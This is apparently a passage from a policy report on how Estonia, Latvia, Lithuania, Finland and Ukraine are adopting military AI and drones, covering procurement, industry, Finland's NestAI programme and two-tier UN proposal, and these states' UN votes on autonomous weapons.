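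The cancellation is well established, but the amount is overstated. A spokesperson for the state procurement agency said about €100 million would go to modernising Estonia's existing CV90s (Fiorenza, 2026, *Estonia cancels CV90 MkIV IFV procurement plans*). That left at most about €400 million for other purposes, and the agency was still planning how to use it, on the advice of the commander of the armed forces. The vehicles would have arrived from 2028, so the cancellation probably freed the money over several years.

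Despite a much-publicised turn to drones, Estonia plans to spend about six times as much on ammunition as on developing uncrewed aircraft in 2027. Of a €2.2 billion defence budget, €632 million is for ammunition and €100 million for developing uncrewed aircraft, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia sets next year’s defence budget at 2.2 billion euros* (2026). Ammunition's share is about 29%, the same as in the plan for 2025 to 2028. Uncrewed aircraft get between 4 and 5%, though total drone spending may be higher, since armed drones could be counted under ammunition or long-range strike.

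Other purchases are large by Estonian standards. ERR's *Estonia to buy €400 million worth of loitering munitions* described a seven-year tender, or about €57 million a year if spread evenly. A loitering munition is a drone that can circle while it or its operator looks for a target, then dives and explodes. Many need an operator's approval to attack, so ordering them does not by itself show that an army is buying autonomous weapons.

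### Estonia's drone and robotics companies

Estonia's defence companies had a turnover of €750 million in 2025, two-thirds of it from exports, and the head of their association expected around €1 billion in 2026. More than a dozen companies develop AI or build it into their products, according to the ministry's strategy. The best known is probably Milrem Robotics, which makes THeMIS, a tracked ground robot that carries supplies, wounded soldiers or weapons.

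Estonian drone firms have tested their products against Russian jamming by sending them to Ukraine. One firm, Electric Wings, sent nearly 1,000 one-way attack drones there in 2025, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonian firms race to build drones and countermeasures* (2026). Its sales manager said the answer to jamming was to launch another drone if the first failed. Krattworks makes aircraft that keep flying after they lose their signal, and nine NATO countries use them, some as moving targets in air-defence exercises. Rantelon used feedback from Ukraine to develop a gun that cuts the link between a drone and its operator. Threod makes quiet reconnaissance drones that watch the ground from tens of kilometres away.

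These different products help explain why a strong drone industry is not much evidence of military AI. Replacing a jammed drone with another requires only a large stock of cheap drones. A drone that keeps flying without a signal needs onboard navigation, which may use AI, but it does not need software that chooses a target.

A company's success abroad is also weak evidence of what its home army has adopted. Estonia's robotics industry is best known for uncrewed land vehicles, but the plan for 2027 does not mention them. Defence Minister Martin Herem, who replaced Pevkur, considers fast delivery more important than buying Estonian-made equipment. That is a sensible priority for a country that fears an attack soon, but it gives local firms less certainty about domestic orders.

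### Latvia's drone coalition and its own forces

Latvia did not have a defence AI strategy when Estonia published its strategy. The Estonian ministry listed Latvia, along with Belgium, Greece and Hungary, among the allies that had announced work on one. Latvia's defence ministry sets policy, and its armed forces have an Autonomous Systems Competence Centre to build expertise in uncrewed systems.

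Latvia has contributed mainly by organising the supply of drones to Ukraine. In February 2024 it and Britain launched an international drone coalition, which about twenty states have joined. The coalition pools money, invites companies to compete, tests their drones and sends them to Ukrainian units. Members pledged €2.75 billion for 2025. That January the British government announced that the coalition would supply 30,000 drones under contracts worth £45 million, or about £1,500 each.

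Co-leading the coalition gives Latvia, a country of 1.9 million people, influence over far more money than it could spend alone. It also brings Latvia into regular contact with manufacturers and with the Ukrainian soldiers who use their drones. Latvian officials can learn which radio links survive jamming before they place orders for their own army. But the coalition's drones go to Ukraine, and many are ordinary FPV drones without AI, so its totals don't measure what Latvia has adopted.

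Latvia's most relevant purchase for its own forces is Blaze, an interceptor drone made by the Latvian company Origin Robotics. A radar detects an incoming drone and directs Blaze towards it. Blaze's camera and software then find and follow the target, and an operator can approve the attack or call it off. This software makes Blaze closer to military AI than most of the equipment the Baltic states are buying. The order alone is not evidence of how many interceptors Latvian units have or how well they work against real attacks.

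Latvia has also made military land available for testing uncrewed systems. Companies need places to fly drones long distances, use explosives and jam radio signals without disrupting airports and telephone networks. Test ranges help Latvia attract manufacturers and compare their products, but the army still has to buy the drones and train people to use them.

### Lithuania and Sky Fortress

The Estonian ministry's survey does not list Lithuania among the allies that have a defence AI strategy or are preparing one, though it could have missed an internal document. Without a strategy, a defence ministry can still buy systems that contain AI, but it is harder to tell who is responsible for them and what they are meant to achieve.

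Lithuania is less constrained by money than Estonia or Latvia. Its defence budget for 2026 is about €4.8 billion, twice Estonia's. It has put money into both heavy armour and drones. It ordered American Switchblade loitering munitions in 2022 and German Leopard 2 tanks in 2024, and it took part in the joint CV90 purchase that Estonia left.

Lithuania's plans for detecting drones draw on Sky Fortress, a network of microphones that Ukraine built during the war. The microphones are mounted on poles across Ukraine and pick up the engine noise of low-flying drones, which radars often miss because hills, trees and the curve of the earth hide them. Software compares each sound with recordings of known engines. When several sensors detect the same drone, the system can calculate its position and course and send both to air-defence crews, who may need only a machine gun on a truck to shoot it down.

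General James Hecker, then the US Air Force's commander in Europe, said in 2024 that Ukraine had nearly 10,000 of these sensors and that each cost $400 to $500. Ukraine covers roughly 600,000 square kilometres, so it had about one sensor for every 60 square kilometres. At the same density, Lithuania would need around 1,100 sensors, costing about half a million dollars. The sensors are much cheaper than a radar, but the full system would cost more than this estimate because it also needs power, data links, maintenance and operators to watch the results around the clock.

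Ukraine's experience may not fully apply to Lithuania. Ukraine's software has processed the sounds of thousands of real attacks, and its crews know how to respond to warnings because they receive them most nights. In Lithuania, nearly all the sounds the network picked up would come from tractors, motorcycles and light aircraft. Even if the software rarely mistook one of these for a drone, false alarms could still outnumber real drones, and crews who kept responding to them might begin to ignore the system. Microphones are also of little use against gliders and balloons, and they have a shorter range in wind.

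In 2025 the Lithuanian government announced that it would teach more than 22,000 people, including schoolchildren, to build and fly drones by 2028. If it meets this target, Lithuania will have a large pool of potential operators in a war, which could matter as much as the size of its drone stock. After a peacetime course, they would still have a lot to learn about flying under fire and through jamming.

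### How drones crossing the border changed priorities

In July 2025 two Russian Gerbera drones, a cheap type that Russia often uses as a decoy, flew into Lithuania from Belarus. Searchers found the second one several days later at a military training ground, carrying explosives. That September about twenty Russian drones entered Poland, where allied fighter jets shot some of them down with missiles that cost far more than the drones. The incidents showed that the Baltic states could not reliably detect small, low-flying aircraft and had few affordable ways to stop them.

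Some of the drones that came down inside NATO territory in 2026 were Ukrainian and had been heading for targets in Russia, according to LRT's *As Estonia shifts funding to air defence, Lithuania says it is already* (2026). Russian interference with satellite navigation can push a long-range drone off course, so a friendly country's weapon can damage a Baltic state without anyone intending to attack it. In late March one of several stray drones hit the chimney of an Estonian power plant, and the state sent the public an alert. Cranny-Evans (2026), in *Estonia cancels CV90 replacement*, connected Estonia's change of plan to these incidents, while Pevkur himself cited lessons from the war in Ukraine and new advice from the commander of the armed forces. The incursions may have brought forward a change that officers already wanted.

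The three governments drew different conclusions about armour. Lithuania responded to Estonia's decision by saying it had already set aside enough for airspace protection. Defense Magazine's *Baltic Defense Divergence* (2026) contrasted Estonia's choice with its neighbours' continued purchases of armoured vehicles. Lithuania could more easily afford both armoured vehicles and airspace protection, while Estonia had to choose and already had CV90s it could modernise.

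Governments also changed who may stop a drone in peacetime. Lithuania's parliament gave its army wider powers to shoot down drones in September 2025. In April 2026 the Estonian government approved a bill that would let the armed forces, the police and operators of critical infrastructure detect and counter suspicious drones. Prime Minister Michal said in Baltic News' *Government unveils new Estonian drone roadmap* (2026) that trained security teams at a power plant could use shotguns or radio jammers under certain conditions. Such laws can matter more than better software, because detecting a drone early achieves little if the people nearby have no authority to stop it.

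The roadmap Estonia published that June also aims to make drones easier to test and speed up their adoption in defence and the wider economy. It includes test zones where companies can fly drones under jamming. The interior ministry is building a drone surveillance system for the eastern border, which it expected to cover all 294 kilometres by the end of 2026. The system was only partly built in mid-October, when the European Commission provisionally approved nearly €32 million for it, according to ERR's *Estonia gets €32m EU funding for 'free world's first line of defense'* (2026).

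The incursions thus led the three states to direct money mainly to detection and air defence. AI can help with these tasks by distinguishing a drone from a bird or recognising an engine, but such uses differ greatly from the weapons that governments discuss in Geneva. Interceptors are closer to those weapons, because a mass attack would put Baltic crews under the same pressure that Ukrainian crews face to drop human approval.

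### How much is in service?

Estonia publishes enough about its purchases for readers to compare plans with deliveries. In February 2026 its defence minister, military commander and procurement chief presented the year's programme in *Sõjaline riigikaitse 2026. aastal* (Pevkur, Merilo and Vaher, 2026). The table combines that programme with later reports.

| Estonian project | Latest reported status | Role of AI |
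|---|---|---|
| FPV drones | large numbers delivered by February 2026, more due that year | none mentioned |
| Loitering munitions | contracts signed, deliveries due in 2026 | none mentioned |
| Low-level air surveillance | first deliveries made by February 2026 | none mentioned |
| Acoustic drone detection | due in 2026 | probably recognises engine sounds |
| Eastern border drone surveillance | partly built in October 2026 | probably helps to classify objects |
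| KOLT battle management system | exists, and the Cyber Command was looking for ways to add AI in 2025 | possible addition |
| Drone Technology Unit, a test centre | fully operational in summer 2027 | could test AI-enabled drones |

The FPV drones are the clearest case of fast adoption. Estonia now has many of these weapons, which were rare in European armies before 2022. But an FPV drone that a pilot steers by hand is not military AI, and the presentation contains no mention of AI. The sensor projects are the most likely to include it, and several of those were incomplete.

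Estonia's forces also rely on simpler methods. Asked about drone warfare in an October 2026 interview, Herem said the country was "not completely unarmed", according to Daily Baltic's *Herem says Estonia is not unarmed in drone warfare* (2026). He noted that Ukrainian soldiers shoot down drones with small arms and that Estonian conscripts practise this too. The training is useful, but it does little to support descriptions of Estonia as a leader in military AI.

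A private donation paid for some of Estonia's newer equipment. The Estonian Ministry of Defence (2026) announced in a newsletter that a fund for reservists had used €100,000 from a non-profit organisation to buy 43 drone detectors in a first round and had distributed them to units across the country. An officer responsible for innovation said such donations could fill gaps faster than normal state procedures. The state could easily have bought the detectors from its €2.4 billion defence budget, but the donation got them to units sooner.

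Public documents probably understate how much AI the Baltic forces use. Modern air-defence systems, sensors and targeting software from abroad often contain some AI, and buyers rarely describe it. For example, Estonia bought the German IRIS-T air-defence system together with Latvia, and the ministry's announcement gives its range of about 40 kilometres but does not describe its software. Armed forces also have good reasons to keep the details from Russia. Adoption may have gone further than the table suggests, but the secrecy is not evidence that it has.

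Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have raised spending, bought drones and changed laws at a pace that was hard to imagine in 2021, but public information does not show that they are adopting AI rapidly. Latvia has made a purchase that clearly involves AI, and Estonia has a serious plan for building the foundations. None of the three has shown anything comparable to Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system, or to Ukraine's large-scale use of terminal guidance.

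### What holds adoption back

The shortage of AI specialists is one problem that money does not fix quickly. Estonia's strategy describes AI expertise across the defence ministry and its agencies as low, with only a few experts who have the relevant education and experience. The education system produces too few technology specialists for the whole economy, and private employers compete for them. The ministry wants to create master's and doctoral programmes in defence AI, but a student who starts such a degree in 2027 will not be an experienced specialist by 2030.

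The armed forces also need people who can operate what they buy. Estonia plans to extend conscription to 12 months for everyone from 2027, partly to give conscripts time to master more complicated weapons. Conscripts would spend about six months in intensive training and then six months on combat duty. Estonian drone makers want the forces to go further, and Electric Wings' sales manager has suggested a drone battalion within conscript service.

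Data is even scarcer. Ukraine has millions of labelled frames of Russian equipment. The Baltic states have nothing comparable, because an army at peace mostly films its own exercises, where the vehicles are Estonian or British rather than Russian. The Estonian strategy calls for long-term data collection and common standards so that units and allies can exchange data. It also acknowledges that the law may have to change before the forces can use AI in classified systems.

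Cooperation with Ukraine could supply some of the missing experience. Estonia and Ukraine signed a drone agreement around the NATO summit in Ankara in July 2026, which opened the way to joint ventures and to making Ukrainian designs in Estonia. Estonia had first delayed the agreement, and Militarnyi's *Estonia Delays Drone Deal With Ukraine* suggested that legal questions and care over how to divide defence resources might explain why. Ukrainian and Estonian companies were already working together on strike drones, interceptors and electronic warfare before the governments signed.

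Shortages across Europe may slow the delivery of drone-detection radars to the Baltic states, experts warned in Euronews' *The Baltic states need more drone-detection radars* (2026). Many European governments realised they lacked these radars at about the same time and turned to the same few manufacturers. Small orders from Estonia or Latvia may not be filled first, which is another reason for interest in cheap microphones.

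Test facilities also take time to set up. Estonia's Drone Technology Unit will have laboratories for air, ground and sea systems and will cost €17.4 million to set up between 2025 and 2027, according to the Nordic Investment Bank. It will open fully about two years after work began, which is quick by Baltic standards, but in Ukraine a new jamming method can make a drone obsolete much sooner.

Faster buying also carries risks, as Estonia learned in 2026. Its National Audit Office criticised the ministry's procurement, and Estonia was found to have paid €70 million for artillery shells for Ukraine to a company that had never sold any. Defence Minister Pevkur resigned on 2 September (Hyatt, 2026, *Estonia's Defense Minister resigns after wasting 70 million euros on faulty ammunition*). The purchase had nothing to do with AI, but officials who have just seen a minister resign over a bad contract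 may want more proof before they sign the next one, especially from a young company whose software they cannot easily assess. Members of parliament have promised closer scrutiny of the armed forces' finances and stock accounting.

There is also a good argument for holding back on large purchases. According to the Estonian strategy, innovation in Ukraine moves in cycles of weeks, and each side soon counters or copies what the other does. A large stock of guided drones bought in 2026 could be of little use in 2029 if Russia has changed its jamming and camouflage by then. This favours buying only enough to train with, keeping factories ready to expand, and requiring suppliers by contract to update their software. Estonia's seven-year tender for loitering munitions could work this way if it lets the army change models as the technology develops. If it fixes the specifications at the start, the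 last deliveries may be years out of date.

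## How does Finland combine military AI with support for limits?

Finland is building up its military AI while supporting new international rules on it, and its government presents the two as parts of one policy. It wants as many states as possible to accept rules on autonomous weapons, and it wants to stay free to develop any weapon that complies with international humanitarian law (IHL). Finland has been fairly clear about what the rules should contain but much less clear about whether they should be legally binding.

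### From support software to a central programme

Until a few years ago, Finland made only modest use of AI in defence for a country with strong civilian AI research. The Finnish Defence Forces first tried it in administration and other support functions. By 2022 the army used AI in dozens of applications, most prominently planning, processing map data, virtual assistants and simulations. Software also predicted when armoured vehicles would need repair, though in one study the maintenance records were too vague for either the AI or a human expert to use. Some of the navy's combat systems and missiles contained a degree of AI, but such functions mostly came with equipment Finland bought ready-made. More ambitious projects were still at the research stage, such as Laykka, a small ground robot that could approach tanks unseen or serve as a mobile mine.

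The Finnish Ministry of Defence also had modest expectations of AI. In 2020 its *Strategic guidelines for developing AI-solutions* suggested that "support intelligence" would often be a better term than artificial intelligence. The ministry thought AI was most useful where people could not cope with the amount of information or the speed required.

The Defence Forces had no separate AI organisation at the time. Each service developed its own applications under a common digitalisation programme, and much of the data was in systems that could not easily share it. Finnish law also limited authorities' use of data for purposes other than the one they had collected it for.

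In October 2025 the Defence Forces presented a data and AI strategy that addresses some of these problems. Nordic Defence Sector, a trade news site, listed its six goals:

- leadership that relies more on data
- secure information management
- effective exchange of information within the forces and with allies
- a better picture of the situation on the battlefield
- automation of routine tasks
- consistent management of information from its creation to its disposal

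The Defence Forces announced the strategy together with two practical steps, a partnership with the company NestAI and a plan for an AI Centre of Excellence. On its own, the strategy could be read as a larger, better organised version of what Finland was already doing, since none of its goals is about weapons. The chief of defence, General Janne Jaakkola, said Finland needed to be among the "forerunners" in this field, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Finnish Defence Forces to advance AI capabilities through strategic partnership with NestAI*.

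The centre started work in early 2026, as planned. Digia, a Finnish software company, is helping it set up its working methods. In Digia's *The Finnish Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre of Excellence started its operations*, the centre's head, Lieutenant Colonel Petteri Hemminki, called it a key part of carrying out the strategy.

The centre is due to reach initial capability in 2028 and full capability in 2032, according to slides from April 2026 (Hemminki, 2026, *Tekoälyosaamiskeskus ja digiturvallisuus*). Its planned organisation covers testing and approval, pilot projects, research, contracts, data management and training. Hemminki also noted that the forces still needed a shared environment for developing and testing AI. One of his examples was a project for an autonomous Arctic ground vehicle, in which the University of Turku works on the algorithms, the digitalisation programme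 provides pilot funding and the army may be able to reuse an old system.

Six years is a long time in military AI. Estonia wants to be able to adopt AI systematically by 2030, and Ukrainian developers update their software within weeks. The Finnish Defence Forces seem aware of the problem. According to Nordic Defence Sector, in 2026 they also began setting up an innovation unit in their research institute so that they can introduce new or modified equipment at short notice, without waiting for normal long-term planning.

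### NestAI brings the programme closer to weapons

NestAI is a young Helsinki company whose executive chairman, Peter Sarlin, previously founded Silo AI. It has raised €100 million from Nokia and Tesi, the Finnish state's investment company, and employs nearly 200 engineers and scientists, according to The Next Web's *Finland’s NestAI is building the AI layer Europe’s militaries want to own* (2026). Its main product, NestOS, is software that runs uncrewed vehicles and command systems from different manufacturers.

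The Finnish Defence Forces develop software with NestAI, the state-owned investment company Tesi has invested in it, and a state agency has supported its work on uncrewed systems, as Business Finland's *NestAI’s develops physical AI for unmanned systems* describes. In May 2026 Patria, a majority state-owned arms manufacturer, announced that it would work with NestAI to put AI into uncrewed aircraft. The Finnish government therefore has an economic as well as a military reason to avoid strict limits on autonomous military systems, although nothing shows that this has influenced its diplomacy.

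NestAI's work is much closer to combat than the automation of routine tasks. In July 2026 the company was beginning to train its own models for uncrewed systems and for commanding troops, with the Finnish and Estonian forces as the first pilot users. Nordic Defence Sector, drawing on the Defence Forces' magazine, reported that the aim is for Finnish forces to be able to operate autonomously even when an enemy disrupts satellite navigation and communications. Nokia and NestAI presented a joint product for such conditions the same month. Jamming is thus pushing Finland towards autonomy, as it did Ukraine, but Finland is not at war and so cannot test the results in combat.

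Finland formalised its cooperation with Estonia on 30 June 2026, when the Finnish defence ministry, the Estonian Defence Forces and NestAI signed a letter of intent. The letter does not commit any of them to spend money, according to the Finnish Defence Forces' *Finland and Estonia Launch Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* (2026). The partners will start with adaptive and learning AI, support for command and control, and autonomous and uncrewed systems, but they must first choose topics for pilot projects. EDR Magazine's *Finland and Estonia launch cooperation on artificial intelligence research and development* (2026) reported that they want open designs that do not tie them to a single supplier, although NestAI is the only company that signed.

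NestAI also opened a research and development centre in Latvia in September 2026, according to nra.lv's *NestAI” paplašina darbību Latvijā, lai attīstītu aizsardzības mākslīgo intelektu NATO austrumu flangā* (2026). It plans a team of more than 50 engineers and researchers in Sweden during 2027, according to Evertiq's *Peter Sarlins försvarsbolag NestAI expanderar till Sverige* (2026).

Little of this proves that Finnish units have autonomous weapons. A pilot user is trying out a product and may never buy it. Singsit (2026), in *Patria demonstrates AI-enabled SWARMR drone system in Finland*, reported that Patria demonstrated the system to a closed audience at a Finnish training area in December 2026, but a demonstration is also some way from service. The drones that have reached the forces include first-person-view models from the Finnish company Insta, supplied under a multi-year €14 million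 contract. According to Rozouvan (2026), in *Insta Group signs FPV UAS deal with Finnish Defence Forces*, they will support large-scale flight training in all brigade-level units. Soldiers can learn to fly such drones without any AI on board.

### What Finland told the United Nations

Finland explained its position on autonomous weapons in a submission to the UN Secretary-General in May 2024. It called international principles or regulations on military AI and autonomy "fundamental" to compliance with international law, and added that states must also be able to develop lawful means of self-defence (Finland, 2024).

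The submission treats these aims as partly complementary. Finland argued that regulation would clarify how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, and that it was necessary to enable the development of lawful technology. An army may hesitate to buy a weapon if it does not know whether the weapon is legal, and a company may hesitate to build it. On this view, a country can want limits partly because agreed rules could remove some of that doubt.

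Finland supported negotiations on an instrument that "could be either politically or legally binding". It also repeated the phrase "without prejudging its nature" from the mandate of the GGE, the expert group in Geneva. It wanted the widest possible group of states to join, including those that develop, produce and use autonomous weapons, because otherwise the instrument would have little practical effect. It did not say whether it would choose a weak text that Russia accepted or a strong treaty that Russia rejected.

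In April 2025, Finland (2025) opened its second submission to the Secretary-General by repeating that principles or regulations are fundamental and that states must be able to develop defence capabilities that comply with international law. Finland said more this time about the military benefits, which it expected to include helping forces process information, decide faster and strike more precisely and at longer range. It added that "technological edge can also compensate for numerical inferiority", the usual argument of a small state with a large neighbour.

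Much of the rest concerned threats below the level of war, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and AI-assisted interference in elections. Finland recommended national principles and policies for responsible military AI but did not mention a binding treaty. The UN had asked this time about military AI other than autonomous weapons, so the omission does not show that Finland had changed its 2024 position on those weapons. The second submission leaves open whether Finland would want binding rules on other military AI, such as software that recommends targets.

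### Which weapons the Finnish proposal would allow

The 2024 submission proposed a two-tier approach. The first tier would ban weapons that operate without any human involvement and outside a responsible human chain of command. Finland's examples were systems that can set their own objectives, or that change or carry out a mission without human validation. Few armies would want such a weapon, since their commanders could not rely on it.

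The second tier would regulate all other weapons with autonomous functions. States would have to guarantee appropriate human involvement, test the weapons, review their legality and make someone accountable for their use. According to a footnote, human involvement "does not always require constant human-machine connection" if the weapon's use otherwise complies with IHL. This is the most important detail for an army that expects jamming. People must limit the targets, the area and the time, and must approve any substantial change to the mission. The weapon must behave predictably.

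The table applies this proposal to five invented cases.

| Case | Likely result under Finland's 2024 proposal |
|---|---|
| A pilot locks a drone onto a truck and software completes the attack | allowed, subject to second-tier rules |
| A crew sends a drone without a radio link to attack tanks in a set area for 30 minutes | allowed if it behaves predictably and complies with IHL |
| A crew sends a drone to attack any person it finds in a set area | not banned as a type, but very hard to use lawfully |
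| A drone moves on to a new area or a new kind of target by itself | not allowed without human approval |
| A weapon sets its own objectives and nobody has validated its mission | banned |

The third case resembles the "Terminator mode" test that a Ukrainian drone maker described. Under the Finnish proposal, its legality would depend on whether civilians, wounded soldiers or surrendering soldiers could have been present and whether the drones could recognise them. The ICRC would prohibit such drones outright, so the two proposals differ most here.

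The submission also says it is vital that "humans retain the decision on the use of force", which is ambiguous in the second case. A crew that launches a drone at whatever tanks are in a valley has decided to use force, but not to destroy any particular tank. Finland probably means the decision to launch. In a paper for the 2020 Geneva talks, it described human involvement as a series of steps from the legal review of the weapon to the end of the mission. A person would decide to launch. After a certain point nobody could intervene, though the software might still abort the attack if it crossed its set boundaries.

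This is a defensible meaning of human control, but many people would expect a stricter one. In a 2024 survey by the Finnish Red Cross, 66% of respondents said it was never acceptable for machines in war to have the power to take lives without human intervention. Some might accept a drone that a person had launched within narrow limits, but others would probably object to that too.

### Software that keeps learning

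Finland's industrial plans for AI that learns may conflict with the limits it has proposed. Sarlin has said European forces need systems that "continue to learn after deployment", and learning AI is one of the first subjects of the cooperation with Estonia. But the 2024 submission requires weapons to act predictably and humans to approve substantial changes to the weapons' missions.

Engineers can collect data from one mission, retrain the model, test it and install the new version before the next mission without conflicting with the proposal. A drone that changes its own criteria for identifying targets during a flight would be much harder to reconcile with the proposal, because no one would have tested the version that carried out the attack.

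Even the safer method creates work for lawyers, because Finland wants legal reviews to be part of any new rules. A model that developers update every month may need at least a short review each time. The AI centre's planned testing and approval function could do part of this work, but the centre will not reach its initial capability until 2028.

### What critics in Finland say

In 2024 the Finnish government sent parliament a report on foreign and security policy. Suomen Stop Killer Robots -verkosto, a network of six Finnish peace and technology organisations, campaigns against autonomous weapons. It responded that Finnish policy appeared to have shifted from taking the initiative on international regulation towards developing and adopting weapons.

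The network based this on the report's wording. The government wanted international regulation, agreements or principles for the "responsible" development and use of AI and autonomous weapons, but also wanted to use new technology for defence. The network objected that the report did not directly seek any ban, restriction or condition, and it doubted that anyone could use such weapons responsibly. It also thought the policy followed the non-binding political declaration that the United States launched in 2023.

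The criticism has some merit, because "regulation, agreements or principles" covers almost any outcome. But according to the same report, the decision to use lethal force must always remain with a human, and Finland should continue not to develop weapons entirely beyond human control. The network quoted this passage too. Finland has kept calling for rules since then. In 2025 it told the UN General Assembly's First Committee that disruptive technologies made regulation "increasingly urgent", and in September that year it was among 42 states that wanted negotiations to begin on the basis of the GGE's draft.

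It is also hard to say how much policy changed, because the network did not quote the earlier policy. The network may be right that the government's foreign policy shifted, but the defence ministry already wanted to protect room for development in 2020. It insisted then that regulation must not prevent AI it considered necessary and ethically justified, and said it did not restrict itself more tightly than the law required.

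The deeper disagreement is about who has to join a treaty. In May 2024, the month of the government's submission, the Finnish civil society organizations behind the network sent the UN their own. They wanted a binding treaty even if some states stayed out, because it would draw a clear line for governments and companies and because a few militarised states should not decide the matter for everyone. As an argument about norms, this is reasonable, since a treaty can make a weapon harder to sell, finance or defend in public, even in countries that have not signed. But it is unlikely to persuade Finland, whose main concern is what Russia will do on its border and which has since left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

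Creutz made a narrower criticism in May 2026, finding that Finland supported the two-tier approach but had failed to state a clear position on a possible treaty. Unlike the network, she did not conclude that Finland had turned towards developing weapons. Her reading fits Finland's 2024 submission better, since it described the content of the rules in some detail and then accepted either legal form.

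### Do the two aims fit together?

Finland's development of military AI is mostly compatible with the limits it supports. Finland would ban weapons that it has little reason to want and regulate those it might need, including drones that keep operating without a radio link. Much of what NestAI is developing could fit within those rules. However, the ban would change little, because Finland says existing law already prohibits autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. Most new limits would come from the regulations, and their effect would depend on how strictly states interpreted phrases such as "appropriate levels of human involvement".

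Finland leaves the legal form of the limits open and would accept either a treaty or a declaration. The difference is especially important for its defence ministry, which does not restrict itself beyond the law, because only a treaty would be legally binding. Accepting either lets Finland side with the states that want negotiations without promising to bind its own forces.

This makes diplomatic sense. The group works by consensus, so a government that insisted on a treaty might have made the September 2026 agreement on content harder to reach. The Geneva talks have been extended to 2028, so Finland may not have to choose for some time.

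Finland would have to decide whether to join if a large group of states began negotiating a treaty outside Geneva without Russia. Its insistence on including the countries that make and use these weapons suggests it would hesitate, but nothing in its submissions rules out joining. Finland could remove some of the doubt now by saying which states would have to take part before it accepted binding rules.

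The Defence Forces could also be more specific about their own practice. Hemminki's slides describe an AI policy that will list permitted and prohibited uses. If the forces published even part of that list, outsiders could see whether a Finnish commander may send a drone to find its own targets, and whether the rule is different when those targets are people.

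## What have these states said and how have they voted at the UN?

None of the five frontline states has voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Ukraine abstained on the 2024 resolution, and Estonia objects to a treaty. Finland voted for the resolution and later joined a call for negotiations. The Baltic states and Ukraine seem to have said little in public about why they voted as they did, so the best clues are the texts they voted on and how those texts changed from year to year.

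### The votes from 2023 to 2026

The General Assembly votes twice on most disarmament resolutions, first in the First Committee in late October or early November and again in plenary some weeks later. The results can differ because governments sometimes change their positions and some delegations miss one of the votes. The table gives the plenary votes for 2023 to 2025 and the committee vote for 2026.

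| State | 78/241 (Dec 2023) | 79/62 (Dec 2024) | 80/57 (Dec 2025) | Committee text (Oct 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | probably yes | abstained | probably yes | not against |
| Latvia | probably yes | abstained | probably yes | not against |
| Lithuania | probably yes | abstained | probably yes | not against |
| Finland | probably yes | yes | probably yes | not against |
| Ukraine | probably yes | abstained | probably yes | not against |
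| All members (yes, no, abstained) | 152, 4, 11 | 166, 3, 15 | 164, 6, 7 | 163, 5, 9 |

The 2024 votes come from the official roll call, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), which lists every member. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) lists the states that opposed the 2023 resolution or abstained, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* does the same for 2025. None of the five states is on the 2023 or 2025 list, so in both years each of them either voted yes or did not vote.

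A yes vote is much more likely than not voting. Of the 180 UN members that neither opposed the 2025 resolution nor abstained, 164 voted for it. In 2023, 152 of 178 did. Ukraine's delegation took part in the December 2025 meeting, because it voted against a resolution on transparency in outer space that day.

The Baltic states did not abstain when the First Committee voted in 2023. The eight abstentions came from China, North Korea, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, according to the United Nations. A Lithuanian diplomat chaired the committee that year. Creutz wrote that the committee had adopted resolutions three years in a row while the Baltic states, among others, abstained, which could be read to mean that they abstained every time.

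Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reported that the 2025 committee vote was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, but did not name the eight states that abstained. Seven states, none of them Baltic, abstained in the plenary less than four weeks later. If those seven had also abstained in the committee, at most one Baltic state could have done so. Several governments may have changed their positions between the two votes, but 2024 is the only year in which the record shows the Baltic states abstaining.

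### Who changed their vote

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania abstained on the resolution in 2024, as did Poland and Romania. The other 22 EU members, including Finland, voted for it. Of NATO's 32 members, only those five states and Türkiye abstained.

States close to Russia voted differently from one another. Norway, which borders Russia, voted yes, as did Finland, Georgia and Moldova. Georgia and Moldova both have Russian troops on territory their governments do not control. In 2025, Moldova and Armenia co-sponsored the resolution, but none of the five frontline states did.

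Abstentions on the resolution fell from 15 in 2024 to 7 in 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Ukraine, Romania, India, Fiji and Syria stopped abstaining, and none voted against it. Israel moved from abstaining to voting no. China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained again, and Argentina joined them after voting yes in 2024. Poland was the only EU member to abstain in 2025.

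The United States voted yes in 2024, when the Baltic states and Ukraine abstained, and no in 2025, when they stopped abstaining. They were therefore not simply copying its vote on these resolutions, though their dependence on the United States may shape their policy in other ways.

The General Assembly adopted two other resolutions on military AI in December 2025. One, on AI in the military domain generally, set up informal exchanges among governments in Geneva and passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. None of the five frontline states opposed it or abstained. In the other, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control over the command systems of nuclear weapons. Nine states, including France, Britain and the United States, voted against it, and 44 abstained. None of the frontline states voted against it, though some may have abstained.

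How the five frontline states voted in October 2026 is less certain. The committee's text that year was stronger than the 2025 text because it called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that only the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it, but he does not name the nine states that abstained. If the seven states that abstained in the 2025 plenary did so again, at most two of the frontline states can have joined them.

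### Did they object to limits or to the forum?

Governments can explain their votes in the First Committee, and these explanations usually show which part of a text they disliked. There are no readily available explanations from the Baltic states or Ukraine for their votes on the autonomous weapons resolutions, but comparing the resolutions gives some indication of what they may have disliked.

In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments and others and to write a report. The report, published in August 2024, reflected 58 submissions from more than 73 countries, one of them Finland's. In the 2024 resolution the Assembly decided to hold open informal consultations in New York in 2025, which Human Rights Watch (2024) described as a new UN forum for the subject. The resolution did not start treaty talks, because the United States and a few other states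 strongly opposed them.

Representatives of 96 states attended the consultations in May 2025, but the resolution Austria and its co-sponsors proposed later that year did not mandate another round. It encouraged states to hold "further exchanges", without specifying how, and called on the CCW parties to finish their work in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots was disappointed and described the text as a modest approach, meant to support the Geneva group without prejudging its outcome.

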